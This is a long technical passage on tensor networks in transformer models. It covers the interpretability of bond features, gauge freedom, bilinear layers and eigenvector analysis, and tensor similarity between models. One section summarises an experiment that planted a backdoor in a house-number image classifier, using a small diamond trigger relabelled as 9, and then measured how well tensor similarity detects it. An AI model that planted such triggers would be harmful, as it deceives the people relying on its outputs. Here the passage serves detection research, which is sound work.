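GQA has a larger cache in total, but it can require each GPU to read less data when a large model's heads are divided among several GPUs. With eight GPUs and Qwen3-32B's layout, each GPU holds one key-value head, so GQA reads only 256 numbers per token on each GPU. MLA reads all 576 on every GPU, because every head uses the whole latent vector. TPA reads 544, because the heads share the vectors $b_r$. Tucker Attention's shared keys should have the same drawback.

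Tensor-network theory does not seem to have guided the design of MQA (2019), GQA (2023) or MLA (2024), which all reduce the memory and bandwidth needed to store and read keys and values. Klein and colleagues worked out the Tucker ranks of all three in 2026 and remarked that, by the standards of classical low-rank approximation, it is unclear what these methods approximate.

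## Do the bonds carry features that people can interpret?

There is little evidence that the bonds carry features that people can interpret. The only direct tests use images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary layer of the same width did better in those tests. Nobody appears to have tested the idea in a language model's attention.

A feature here is something inside a network whose activity tracks a property a person can name, such as a loop in a digit or an opening bracket in a text. Researchers usually look for features in a layer's inputs and outputs, because a weight matrix has nothing between them. Hamreras and colleagues argue that the bonds of a matrix product operator (MPO) are new places to look.

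### The stack view

Their argument starts from what they call the stack view, in which an MPO layer is a sequence of sparse linear layers, one for each tensor. Let the input $x$ have the digits $j_1, j_2, j_3$ and the output the digits $i_1, i_2, i_3$. The first layer replaces the first input digit with the first output digit and a bond index:

$$h_{i_1 \alpha_1 j_2 j_3} = \sum_{j_1} G^{(1)}_{i_1 j_1 \alpha_1}\, x_{j_1 j_2 j_3}.$$

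The second layer does the same for the second digit, and the third produces the output. For a chain of $N$ tensors, layer $n$ is the matrix

$$L^{(n)} = \mathbb{1}_{I_1 \cdots I_{n-1}} \otimes G^{(n)} \otimes \mathbb{1}_{J_{n+1} \cdots J_N}, \qquad W = L^{(N)} \cdots L^{(2)} L^{(1)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}_m$ is the identity matrix of size $m$, and $G^{(n)}$ is flattened so that its rows carry $(i_n, \alpha_n)$ and its columns $(\alpha_{n-1}, j_n)$. The identity matrices make the layer sparse, since they pass every other digit through unchanged.

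In the running example of a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix with two bonds of dimension 20, 1% of the entries in each layer are nonzero, and each stored number appears 100 times. The stack computes exactly what the MPO computes, and its two intermediate vectors of 20,000 numbers each are new places to look for features.

It is less clear what a single bond feature is. The first bond has 20 values, but each occurs at 1,000 positions in the vector $h$, one for every combination of $i_1$, $j_2$ and $j_3$, so getting one activity per bond value requires some way of pooling those positions. The stack is also not unique, because starting from the last tensor instead of the first gives the same output, but the first bond then carries different numbers, indexed by $j_1$, $i_2$ and $i_3$.

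### The MNIST experiments

Hamreras and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of images of the digits 0 to 9. Their network had a tensorised layer with a bond of dimension 32, and they treated the 32 bond values as candidate features. A purity score measured how selective each feature was for one digit. The purity was 0.83 over five random seeds.

A second experiment counted how many of the bond's features were shared between digits. At the main threshold of 1.0, all 32 were. The experiment also tried other thresholds, which matters because the count can depend heavily on the threshold. A feature can have high purity and still be shared, since it may respond mostly to one digit and also pass the threshold for another. But such widespread sharing makes it hard to call the bond a set of digit detectors.

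In the control, an ordinary dense layer with 32 units had a purity of 0.93, so the selectivity does not come from the tensor form. A network trained to tell digits apart tends to develop digit-selective units throughout, and here the bond made them less selective.

One possible reason is that most ordinary layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Mixing two units before the function changes the result, so the units form a preferred set of axes. An MPO has no nonlinear step between its tensors, so the values of a bond don't form preferred axes in the same way.

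Hamreras and colleagues reply that the gain lies in having additional structure to examine, not in purer features. They are right that a dense matrix has no internal spaces and an MPO does. But internal spaces are easy to create. For any invertible matrix $X$,

$$W = (W X^{-1})\,X,$$

and the numbers $Xx$ between the two factors are new too, although a random $X$ makes them meaningless. New places to look are useful only if they show something that the old ones hide.

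There is more reason to expect interpretable features in a narrow bond than in a random $X$, because a narrow bond limits what can pass from one part of the layer to the next. A low-rank factorisation also does this, and it is easier to interpret because each value of its bond connects one input direction to one output direction. To support the reply, an experiment would have to find something in the MPO's bonds that neither the dense units nor a low-rank bond of similar size reveals, which the purity comparison does not do.

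### Why the coordinates of a bond are arbitrary

Hamreras and colleagues mention gauge freedom in footnotes, but it affects the main result directly. Suppose a bond has two values. The first has activity 1 for every image of a 3 and 0 for every 8, and the second does the opposite. Now insert the matrix

$$X = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

on the bond and its inverse into the next tensor. A 3 now produces the activities $(0.71, 0.71)$ and an 8 produces $(0.71, -0.71)$. Two perfectly selective features have become two that respond equally strongly to both digits, and the network's output is the same for every image.

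A change of gauge can also make features look interpretable. The average bond activity for each of the ten digits gives ten vectors of 32 numbers each. If these vectors are linearly independent, some $X$ turns them into the first ten coordinate axes. Ten bond features then respond, on average, to exactly one digit each, whatever the network has learned. A purity score therefore depends on the choice of gauge as well as on the network. A count of shared features does too, because multiplying one bond coordinate by ten, and dividing by ten in the next tensor, can push that coordinate over a fixed threshold unless the activities are normalised first.

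Physicists know this problem well. *Tensor Networks* (2012) warns that two chains for the same quantum state may look very different if their gauges are incompatible, and recommends choosing one standard representative to break the gauge freedom "by hand". The usual choice is the canonical form, which fixes the gauge in two stages.

1. Require each tensor to preserve lengths. *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013) gives the condition for a chain. For an MPO it becomes $\sum_{i,j} G^{(n)}_{ij}\, G^{(n)\top}_{ij} = \mathbb{1}$, where $G^{(n)}_{ij}$ is the matrix that links the two neighbouring bonds for one pair of digits. This is only a partial fix. As *Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance* (2016) explains, a unitary matrix can still act on the bond, which for real numbers means a rotation or reflection. On a bond of dimension 32, the free parameters fall from 1,024 to 496.
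2. Put a small matrix $C$ on the bond, with length-preserving tensors on both sides. The *Les Houches Lecture Notes on Tensor Networks* (2025) call it the pivot matrix and point out that it holds the information about how the two sides are correlated. An SVD of $C$ then picks out axes and puts them in order of their singular values.

When some singular values are equal, their axes can still rotate among themselves. *Gauge fixing, canonical forms and optimal truncations in tensor networks* (2018) notes this limit for both this rule and the paper's extension of it to networks with loops.

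Nearly equal values cause almost as much trouble in practice. Suppose $C$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.99. Adding 0.01 to each of the two off-diagonal entries rotates the axes by about 32 degrees. Singular values in language-model weights often decay slowly, so many adjacent values are close together. A little more training could therefore change what a bond coordinate represents while hardly changing the layer.

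The SVD rule makes the coordinates reproducible, which helps if two people want to discuss the same one, but it does not make them meaningful. It gives perpendicular patterns that account for as much of the squared weights as possible, and it uses no data about the network's inputs. A rule that weighted the inputs by how often they occur, or one that favored sparse activity, would give different coordinates.

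Training may not pick out interpretable axes for the bond either. If the initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution with equal variance and trained by plain gradient descent, every rotation of the bond is equally likely. Weight decay doesn't change this, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which rotations leave unchanged. Optimisers such as Adam treat the coordinates separately and might favour some axes, but nobody has shown that these axes are easier to interpret.

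One way around the problem is to use only quantities that don't depend on the choice of gauge. *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* (2026) trains a chain of tensors as a two-class classifier, with one tensor for each input feature. It then computes an entropy for each feature, which measures how strongly the chain ties that feature to all the others. When the data were resampled, these entropies were more stable than Shapley values, a common measure of how much each input contributes to a prediction. Part of that difference could come from the models, because the Shapley values were computed for a separate classifier based on decision trees. The method ranks inputs that already have names and does not find new features on the bonds.

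*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares whole models by the functions their tensors compute, so differences of gauge do not affect the comparison. The method works only on models built without the usual nonlinear functions. It can show that two parts do the same job, but a person still has to work out what that job is.

### Bond values as hidden variables

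In some tensor networks, the values of a bond do have a clear meaning. Suppose a tensor lists the joint probabilities of several variables, and it has a CP decomposition

$$P_{i_1 \ldots i_N} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, a^{(1)}_{i_1 r} \cdots a^{(N)}_{i_N r}.$$

If every number on the right is non-negative, the $\lambda_r$ sum to one, and each column of each factor sums to one, then $r$ is a hidden variable. The model first picks a class $r$ with probability $\lambda_r$, then draws each observed variable independently given that class. If the variables were words, the classes might be topics. Statisticians call this a naïve Bayes model.

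Tarasov and colleagues give the corresponding result for chains. A tensor train with non-negative, suitably normalised tensors is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state can change from one position to the next and produces an observation at each. The bond dimension is the number of possible hidden states.

Neither reading applies to ordinary weight tensors. Weights can be negative and need not add up to one, so a bond value has no probability and the chain does not describe a random process. Tarasov and colleagues warn that "matrix-valued Markov chain", a name sometimes used for an MPO, is only a mnemonic. They conclude that factors of embeddings, attention tensors or activations are not automatically topics, syntactic roles or other hidden variables.

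Imposing non-negativity would restrict the gauge but not always fix it. If all the entries on both sides of a bond are strictly positive, any $X$ close enough to the identity leaves them positive, so the factorisation is still not unique. Non-negativity would also severely restrict attention weights. If a QK matrix had no negative entries, two stream coordinates with the same sign could never lower the score between two tokens.

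The attention pattern is a more natural candidate, since its entries are non-negative and each row adds up to one. We could factorise it as $A_{ij} = \sum_r P(r \mid i)\, P(j \mid r)$, where $r$ is a hidden class that links tokens. But this would describe the head's behaviour on one text rather than its weights.

A bond that lacks a probabilistic meaning could still have another kind of meaning. People can name many of the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, even though those directions are not probabilities. But without a probabilistic meaning, a bond's resemblance to a hidden Markov model does not by itself provide an interpretation.

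### No test in a language model's attention

Two recent surveys suggest that little has been done, since neither describes a test of bond features in a language model. *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2023; November 2026 version) calls interpretability "largely underexplored" in this field and lists gauge freedom among the physical concepts whose meaning in neural networks is still an open question. The interpretability section of the survey by Tarasov and colleagues covers Taylor's diagrams, TensorLens and a few models with multilinear parts.

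The closest work is by Chen and colleagues, who studied fine-tuned attention weights and measured the entropy at every bond of the updates to the query and value matrices. Their main experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and they also studied one with 8 billion. When they trained updates directly as a tensor chain, they found qualitatively similar entropies. But entropy only measures how strongly the two sides of a bond are correlated, and they did not examine what any single bond value responds to.

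Chen and colleagues describe their entropies as "basis-independent". The entropies don't depend on the basis of the bond, since a change of gauge does not change the singular values, but they do depend on the basis of the residual stream.

The digit results would be a poor guide to attention even if they were stronger. MNIST comes with ten labels, so there is an obvious list of things for a feature to detect, and pixels have a natural layout that the coordinates of the residual stream lack. The bonds would also carry something more complicated than a property of one token. Split each index of a $768 \times 768$ QK matrix as $24 \times 32$, and an MPO with one bond writes it as

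$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \sum_{\alpha} A_\alpha \otimes B_\alpha,$$

where $A_\alpha$ is $24 \times 24$ and $B_\alpha$ is $32 \times 32$. If $X_i$ is the stream vector of token $i$ arranged as a $24 \times 32$ grid, bond value $\alpha$ contributes

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(X_i^{\top} A_\alpha X_j B_\alpha^{\top}\right)$$

to the score before scaling. This is an entire comparison of two tokens, in which $A_\alpha$ mixes 24 groups of coordinates that nothing in training put together. The bond that a head already has between its query and key weights is simpler, because each of its values multiplies one number from the query by one number from the key. Researchers who want readable directions in attention therefore usually start from the singular vectors of the QK and OV matrices instead.

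Attention weights can contain interpretable parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into subcomponents without using tensor bonds, and finds two subcomponents of a key matrix that activate on opening brackets and similar delimiters. So the lack of results for bonds does not mean that the weights contain nothing interpretable.

A convincing test would fix the gauge rule before anyone looked at the features. It would compare the bond coordinates with random rotations of the same bond and with a low-rank factorisation of the same size. If people could name the chosen coordinates no more often than the rotated ones, the rule would not have made the bond easier to interpret. The test should also remove one bond value at a time and check whether the model's predictions change as people would expect from its name.

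### Tensorised sparse autoencoders

Hamreras and colleagues also propose to tensorise the sparse autoencoder, the tool that people use to find features. It turns a model's activations into a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the activations from them. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with stream vectors of 2,304 numbers, an encoder with 16,384 features has about 38 million weights. Splitting the indices as $48 \times 48$ and $128 \times 128$ and using an MPO with one bond of dimension 100 would reduce this to 1.2 million.

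They report no experiment with such an autoencoder, and nobody else seems to have published one. In some ways the idea is more promising than reading the bonds of a trained model. The features would come after the encoder's nonlinear step, so gauge freedom on the bond would not affect them. Training would also decide which features share a digit. Features with the same digit share ingredients, so the digits could come to mark families of related features. The digits on the stream side would still be arbitrary, because the autoencoder cannot rearrange a model that has already been trained.

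Two published designs are related. PolySAE, as Tarasov and colleagues describe it, keeps an ordinary encoder but lets the decoder use products of two or three features, with a low-rank tensor factorisation to limit the number of extra weights. KronSAE is more closely related, because it builds many features from a smaller number of factors, though it is not an MPO. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested it on the residual streams of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*.

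KronSAE divides its features into groups, which Kurochkin and colleagues call heads, although they have nothing to do with attention heads. Each group computes two short lists of numbers from the activation, $u_1, \ldots, u_m$ and $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, called pre-latents. Each pair then gives one feature:

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{u_i v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

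A feature can therefore be active only when both of its pre-latents are active. With $m = n = 4$, a dictionary of 16,384 features needs 1,024 groups and 8,192 pre-latents, which halves the encoder. Across the settings they tried, Kurochkin and colleagues could cut the encoder's arithmetic by more than 40% and lose less than 1% of the explained variance.

They also had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the descriptions matched the feature's activity. By this measure, KronSAE's features were easier to interpret than those of a standard sparse autoencoder, so a factorised encoder can help find features.

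The pre-latents themselves were much harder to interpret than the features built from them, and some responded to several unrelated things, which is less encouraging for bonds. Requiring both numbers to be positive constrains each pre-latent separately and rules out rotating them, so gauge freedom can't be the reason. Kurochkin and colleagues expect such mixing when fewer encoder units have to support the same number of features. In the example, each pre-latent serves four features. In an MPO encoder, one bond value would generally contribute to all 16,384 features, so it would probably be even harder to interpret.

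## What can be read from the weights of a transformer built only from multilinear layers?

Researchers have read stroke patterns from the weights of small multilinear image classifiers, and a small circuit from the weights of a language model. They can also tell from the weights that two such models differ, but usually not what the difference means. No published work explains a whole multilinear language model, even one as small as GPT-2 small.

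This programme starts by changing the model, instead of looking for structure in the bonds of an existing one. Replacing the softmax and the feed-forward layer's nonlinear function with products of linear functions makes the model compute a polynomial, which one fixed set of tensors describes for every input. By contrast, the tensor that Atad and colleagues build for an ordinary transformer changes with each text. Designers also drop layer normalisation or use a version that becomes a constant after training.

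### The feed-forward layer as a three-way tensor

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed starting with the feed-forward layer, which the earlier mathematics of transformer circuits had left out. In place of the nonlinear function, a bilinear layer applies two matrices to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

$$F(x) = D\big((Lx) \odot (Rx)\big).$$

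Writing out one output coordinate shows the tensor:

$$F(x)_a = \sum_{j,k} B_{ajk}\, x_j x_k, \qquad B_{ajk} = \sum_{m} D_{am} L_{mj} R_{mk}.$$

The tensor $B$ has one output index and two input indices, and gives the weight of each pair of inputs in each output. The second formula is a CP decomposition with one term per hidden unit. With stream vectors of 768 numbers and 2,048 hidden units, $B$ has 453 million entries, while the three matrices have 4.7 million in total.

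The index $m$ has almost no gauge freedom. The layer multiplies entry by entry, so one can reorder and rescale the hidden units but not mix them freely. The tensor $B$ is still ambiguous because $x_j x_k$ equals $x_k x_j$, so only the sum $B_{ajk} + B_{akj}$ affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average removes this ambiguity. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrized tensors agree, even if their weight matrices differ.

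A purely quadratic layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. Appending a constant 1 to the input fixes this, because products with the constant supply linear terms.

Sharkey combined this tensor with the sum over attention heads in a one-layer transformer. The input to the feed-forward layer is the original residual stream plus the output of each head, so the layer's output is a sum over pairs of these sources. With 12 heads, there are 13 sources and 91 distinct pairs, counting each source paired with itself. Each term describes how the two sources in a pair interact. The attention patterns in Sharkey's formula still come from a softmax.

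### Eigenvectors for one output direction

A three-way tensor is hard to read directly, so Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduce it to a matrix by analyzing one output at a time.

1. Choose a direction $u$ in the layer's output that already means something, such as the direction that raises the score of the digit 3.
2. Form the matrix $Q_{jk} = \sum_a u_a B_{ajk}$ and make it symmetric.
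3. Find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$. For a symmetric matrix the eigenvalues are real and the eigenvectors are perpendicular.
4. The output along $u$ is then a weighted sum of squares:
$$u \cdot F(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

This is exact and uses no data. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions account for most of the output.

The smallest useful case is a layer that multiplies two inputs, $F(x) = x_1 x_2$. Its symmetric matrix is

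$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ and eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The sum of squares becomes

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

When only one input is active, the two squares cancel. When both inputs equal 1, the first square gives 1 and the second gives 0. The layer therefore works like an AND gate, but its eigenvectors are a sum and a difference of the inputs, so a person who looked at them separately could miss the gate.

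If an output is a single product of two linear functions, one can recover both functions, because a quadratic factors this way in only one way, up to order and scale. This no longer works when the layer adds a second product. The function $x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4$ has the eigenvalues $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$, and because these repeat, the eigenvectors are not unique. Many other pairs of products give the same function, so this output alone does not show which inputs are multiplied together. The layer's other outputs may show this.

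### What the eigenvectors show in images

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on classifiers with a single bilinear layer, trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The top eigenvectors for a digit looked like strokes of that digit or the whole digit. For a 5, the first two responded to the top stroke at different positions, and the next two to the bottom curve. The top eigenvectors for clothing responded to edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

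The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) kept just 10 eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, an eigenvector can look like a 1 and help to detect 1s without being a detector of 1s by itself. In the same paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines, so it probably cancels the response to 4s.

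How readable the patterns were also depended on how the model was trained. Without added noise, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which the digits seldom reach. Pearce and colleagues used this pattern to test the method by building image masks from the model's weights alone. These masks lowered accuracy more than randomly shuffled masks did. The eigenvectors therefore point to directions that the model uses.

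In another test with a known answer, the model had to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The decomposition found one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the target picture. The method clearly succeeded, but the task suits it unusually well because squaring gives the same result for a picture and its negative. The test also used a newly trained bilinear model, because the method does not work on the convolutional or ReLU-style networks that such puzzles usually use.

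### What they show in language

Language models have no natural list of output directions like the ten digits. Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations, so this part of the method needs data.

The main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple short stories, which has bilinear feed-forward layers but ordinary attention. One output feature activates when a negation such as "not" occurs with features that favour words like "bad", and it raises the probability of words like "good". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, as they would be for the product $x_1 x_2$. Factoring that pair gives two input directions with a cosine of −0.03, so the circuit is close to a product of two unrelated inputs, negation and sentiment.

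The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66 over the inputs where it was active. That accounts for about 44% of the variance, so the AND gate is part of the computation but not all of it. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit by hand.

They also checked many features at once, in models of up to 335 million parameters. Using one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activity, and using two gave more than 0.75 for most features. But the result depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed. So the low rank comes partly from the chosen output directions, not only from the weights.

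### Attention without the softmax

An attention head becomes a polynomial if the product of two query-key scores replaces the softmax. The head now has two query matrices and two key matrices:

$$h(X)_i = \sum_{j \le i} \big(x_i^{\top} M_1 x_j\big)\big(x_i^{\top} M_2 x_j\big)\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad M_1 = W_{Q1}^{\top} W_{K1}, \quad M_2 = W_{Q2}^{\top} W_{K2}.$$

The vector $x_i$ appears twice and $x_j$ three times, so the output has degree five. For one pair of tokens, the head's tensor has five input indices and one output index, and it is simply an outer product of three matrices:

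$$T_{abcdef} = (M_1)_{bd}\,(M_2)_{ce}\,(W_{OV})_{af}.$$

With residual stream vectors of 768 numbers, the full tensor would have about $2 \times 10^{17}$ entries, so researchers work with its factors instead. Rotary position encoding can be included as before, by putting a rotation inside each attention score.

Polynomial degrees multiply from layer to layer. One attention layer followed by one bilinear layer gives degree 10, and twelve such blocks give degree up to $10^{12}$. The model is an exact tensor network, but nobody could write out its polynomial term by term.

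Unlike softmax attention weights, bilinear attention weights can be negative and don't add up to one. Bilinear attention is also less selective. To give one token 1,000 times the weight of another, a softmax head needs a score gap of about 7, while a bilinear head needs both of its scores for that token to be about 32 times larger. In Taylor's induction example, where the softmax put nearly all the attention on matching tokens, squaring the scores would give a match only 1.8 times the weight of a mismatch. A trained model can adapt its parameters to this, but it needs another way to ignore most of the text.

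The best evidence on how multilinear layers affect training comes from four language models of about 500 million parameters, trained on web text until they reached the same loss. Each combined softmax or bilinear attention with gated or bilinear feed-forward layers. Changing the feed-forward layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear version needed about 4% more training batches, and the extra query and key matrices gave the models with bilinear attention about 10% more parameters. At the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size. These models also normalised their queries and keys, a non-polynomial step. The 4% is therefore a rough estimate for something close to a multilinear transformer, and is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

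Bilinear attention could save computation on long texts. A product of two dot products is itself a dot product of longer vectors,

$$(q_1 \cdot k_1)(q_2 \cdot k_2) = (q_1 \otimes q_2)\cdot(k_1 \otimes k_2),$$

so a head can keep a running sum over earlier tokens instead of comparing every pair. For a head of size 128, the long vectors have 16,384 entries, and the running sum takes less arithmetic than softmax attention only beyond about 16,000 tokens. The sum holds 2.1 million numbers per head, as many as an ordinary KV cache for 8,192 tokens. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) calls exact polynomial features impractical for real models. It describes a design called BASED that first shrinks the queries and keys, then uses a second-order polynomial, and adds ordinary attention over nearby tokens.

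### Tensor similarity

Once a model is a polynomial, one can ask whether two models compute the same one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define a cosine similarity between whole networks,

$$\operatorname{sim}(\mathcal A, \mathcal B) = \frac{\langle \mathcal A, \mathcal B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle \mathcal A, \mathcal A\rangle\,\langle \mathcal B, \mathcal B\rangle}}, \qquad \langle \mathcal A, \mathcal B\rangle = \mathbb E\big[\mathcal A(x)\cdot \mathcal B(x)\big],$$

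where the average runs over inputs $x$ whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed. For polynomials this average has a formula in the weights, so computing it takes no data. If two models each have one quadratic output, with symmetric matrices $P$ and $S$, it is

$$\mathbb E\big[(x^{\top} P x)(x^{\top} S x)\big] = 2\operatorname{tr}(PS) + \operatorname{tr}(P)\operatorname{tr}(S).$$

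For example, $x_1^2$ and $x_1 x_2$ have similarity 0, while $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have similarity $1/3$, because both are always positive.

For a deep model, the method works upwards through the layers, using each layer's weights to update a table of inner products between the hidden coordinates of the two models. This avoids building the full tensor, but the result is approximate because the method makes each layer's tensor symmetric separately. Doing so for the whole model would take too much computation. The algorithm for bilinear layers in the paper's appendix also includes only the first term of the formula above, so it would give $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ a score of 0 instead of $1/3$.

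Because the similarity is computed layer by layer, two models with more than one layer can compute the same function and still get a low score. Suppose one two-layer model computes $(x_1 x_2)(x_3 x_4)$ and another computes $(x_1 x_3)(x_2 x_4)$. These are the same function, but no hidden product of the first model matches one of the second, so every entry in the table is 0 and so is the final similarity. A score of 1 still guarantees that two models compute the same function up to a positive factor.

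The assumption that inputs are normally distributed is also a concern, because token vectors are not. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the assumption with nine input distributions on a toy task, in which models had to find the second-largest of four numbers. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It fell to 0.61 when one of the four numbers was always −10, because many weights then had no effect on the answer. Language seems closer to this exception, since real texts cover a tiny part of the input space. Most of the toy models also performed poorly. They reached at most about 50% accuracy on the six distributions symmetric about zero, because a bilinear layer without a constant input gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$.

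### Four experiments with tensor similarity

Three of the experiments used models with a single bilinear layer, which avoid the problem with deep models. In the first, the researchers planted a backdoor in a classifier of house-number photographs by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling them 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The table shows how well each measure separated versions of the model saved before the attack from those saved after it, calculated as the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

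| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity was the best measure that did not require knowing the trigger, and looking at the outputs separately pointed to the right digit. This requires a clean earlier version of the model for comparison. It shows only that the computation behind "9" changed, which could also happen in harmless training, and it doesn't reveal the diamond.

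The second experiment trained the same kind of classifier on the digits 0 to 4, added the others one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later restored it. The versions of the tensor's "9" part from different stages fell into two clear groups. After 9 was removed, this part resembled the versions from before the model had learned the digit. After a control stage with more training on all ten digits, it stayed in the same group as those from the other models that could recognize 9. This is good evidence that the measure can distinguish a change in function from ordinary further training.

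In the third, a model learned to add numbers modulo 113. Such models often memorise the training examples first and only much later do well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. Tensor similarity divided training into the initial weights, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the model kept changing after it reached perfect accuracy on new examples. The researchers could explain this because they already knew that such models use a small set of frequencies, and a separate analysis showed that these frequencies were still settling.

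Only the fourth experiment used attention. Its model had two bilinear attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters, and was trained on about 4 billion tokens. Across 101 versions saved during training, tensor similarity showed several distinct periods, while the other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not determine what changed between these periods.

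Some of the periods may not reflect changes in the function the model computes. One of the other measures compared the models' outputs on normally distributed inputs, which is what tensor similarity is meant to calculate, but it didn't show the same periods. The layer-by-layer approximation could explain the mismatch. Sampling could also explain it, because two attention layers give a polynomial of degree up to 25, whose average can depend on very rare inputs. For $x^{25}$ in one variable, the inputs that contribute most to the average squared output are about seven standard deviations from zero, and almost no random sample contains one. If the average does depend on such inputs, even an exact calculation would reflect the models' behavior on extreme inputs more than on text.

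### A canonical form for deep models

Comparing models doesn't show what any one of them computes. Repeating the eigendecomposition at each layer could trace a deep model, but every eigenvector needs its own decomposition in the layer below. With 300 eigenvectors per layer, each output has up to 90,000 paths through two layers and up to 27 million through three.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this growth in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* by choosing one set of directions for each bond between layers. They extend the canonical form of tensor chains to a stack of bilinear layers, which unfolds into a tree because each layer uses two copies of the layer below.

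1. Starting at the input, change coordinates so that each layer's tensor preserves lengths, and multiply the leftover matrix into both inputs of the next layer.
2. Starting at the output, calculate how much each direction on a bond contributes to the whole model's tensor. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix become the new coordinates, in order of importance.
3. Drop the least important directions.

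The order of importance accounts for everything above and below the bond, unlike a separate SVD of each layer. Dooms and colleagues tested the method on a three-layer classifier of house-number photographs with hidden vectors of 256 numbers. They could remove about 70% of the bond dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. The next table gives the effective number of directions on each bond, a measure that counts stronger directions more heavily.

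| Method | Bond 0 | Bond 1 | Bond 2 | Bond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of each layer | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| Canonical form | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

The canonical form found much more structure than the SVD, but this model was also easier to interpret than its depth suggests. In the first two layers, products with the constant input made up about 90% of the norm, so those layers were close to linear and only the last layer did much multiplying. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as they would in a one-layer model, and the results looked like digits.

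In the paper's table, these networks were 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate than ordinary ones at every depth, although the abstract says that they match. The three-layer version reached 85.4%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network with one layer.

A harder problem is that a few directions can still have many connections. Each direction in one layer can depend on every pair of directions in the layer below. With 13 directions, each output has 91 possible connections, which a person could perhaps check, but with 500 it has 125,250. The canonical form does not make these connections sparse. Rotating the directions could reduce the number of connections, but the directions must stay perpendicular, and a model's natural features may not be. If a layer multiplies two features that overlap, perpendicular coordinates spread that one product over several connections. Pearce and colleagues suggest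 dropping the requirement that directions be perpendicular and looking for a sparse decomposition of the tensor, but nobody has yet solved this for a deep model.

Size is another limit, because the amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the hidden dimension and the memory with the third. At 4,096 dimensions, one layer's tensor would have 69 billion entries and take up 137 GB at 16 bits per entry. The test also included no attention layers.

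### Can existing models be converted?

Deployed language models are not built only from multilinear layers. Tarasov and colleagues note that gated feed-forward layers are the default and conclude that getting a bilinear one "requires training from scratch". They add that the three matrices of a gated layer can still be stacked into a tensor, but that this tensor no longer describes what the layer computes.

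Gated layers are close relatives of bilinear ones, however. The common version, SwiGLU, which Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 use, is

$$D\big(\operatorname{swish}_\beta(Lx) \odot Rx\big), \qquad \operatorname{swish}_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-\beta z}},$$

with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the function is just $z/2$, and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues used this to convert TinyLlama-1.1B, a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ steadily to zero over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text without the change, which is about 5% in perplexity, and the gap was still closing. So a model of this size does not need training from scratch to get bilinear feed-forward layers.

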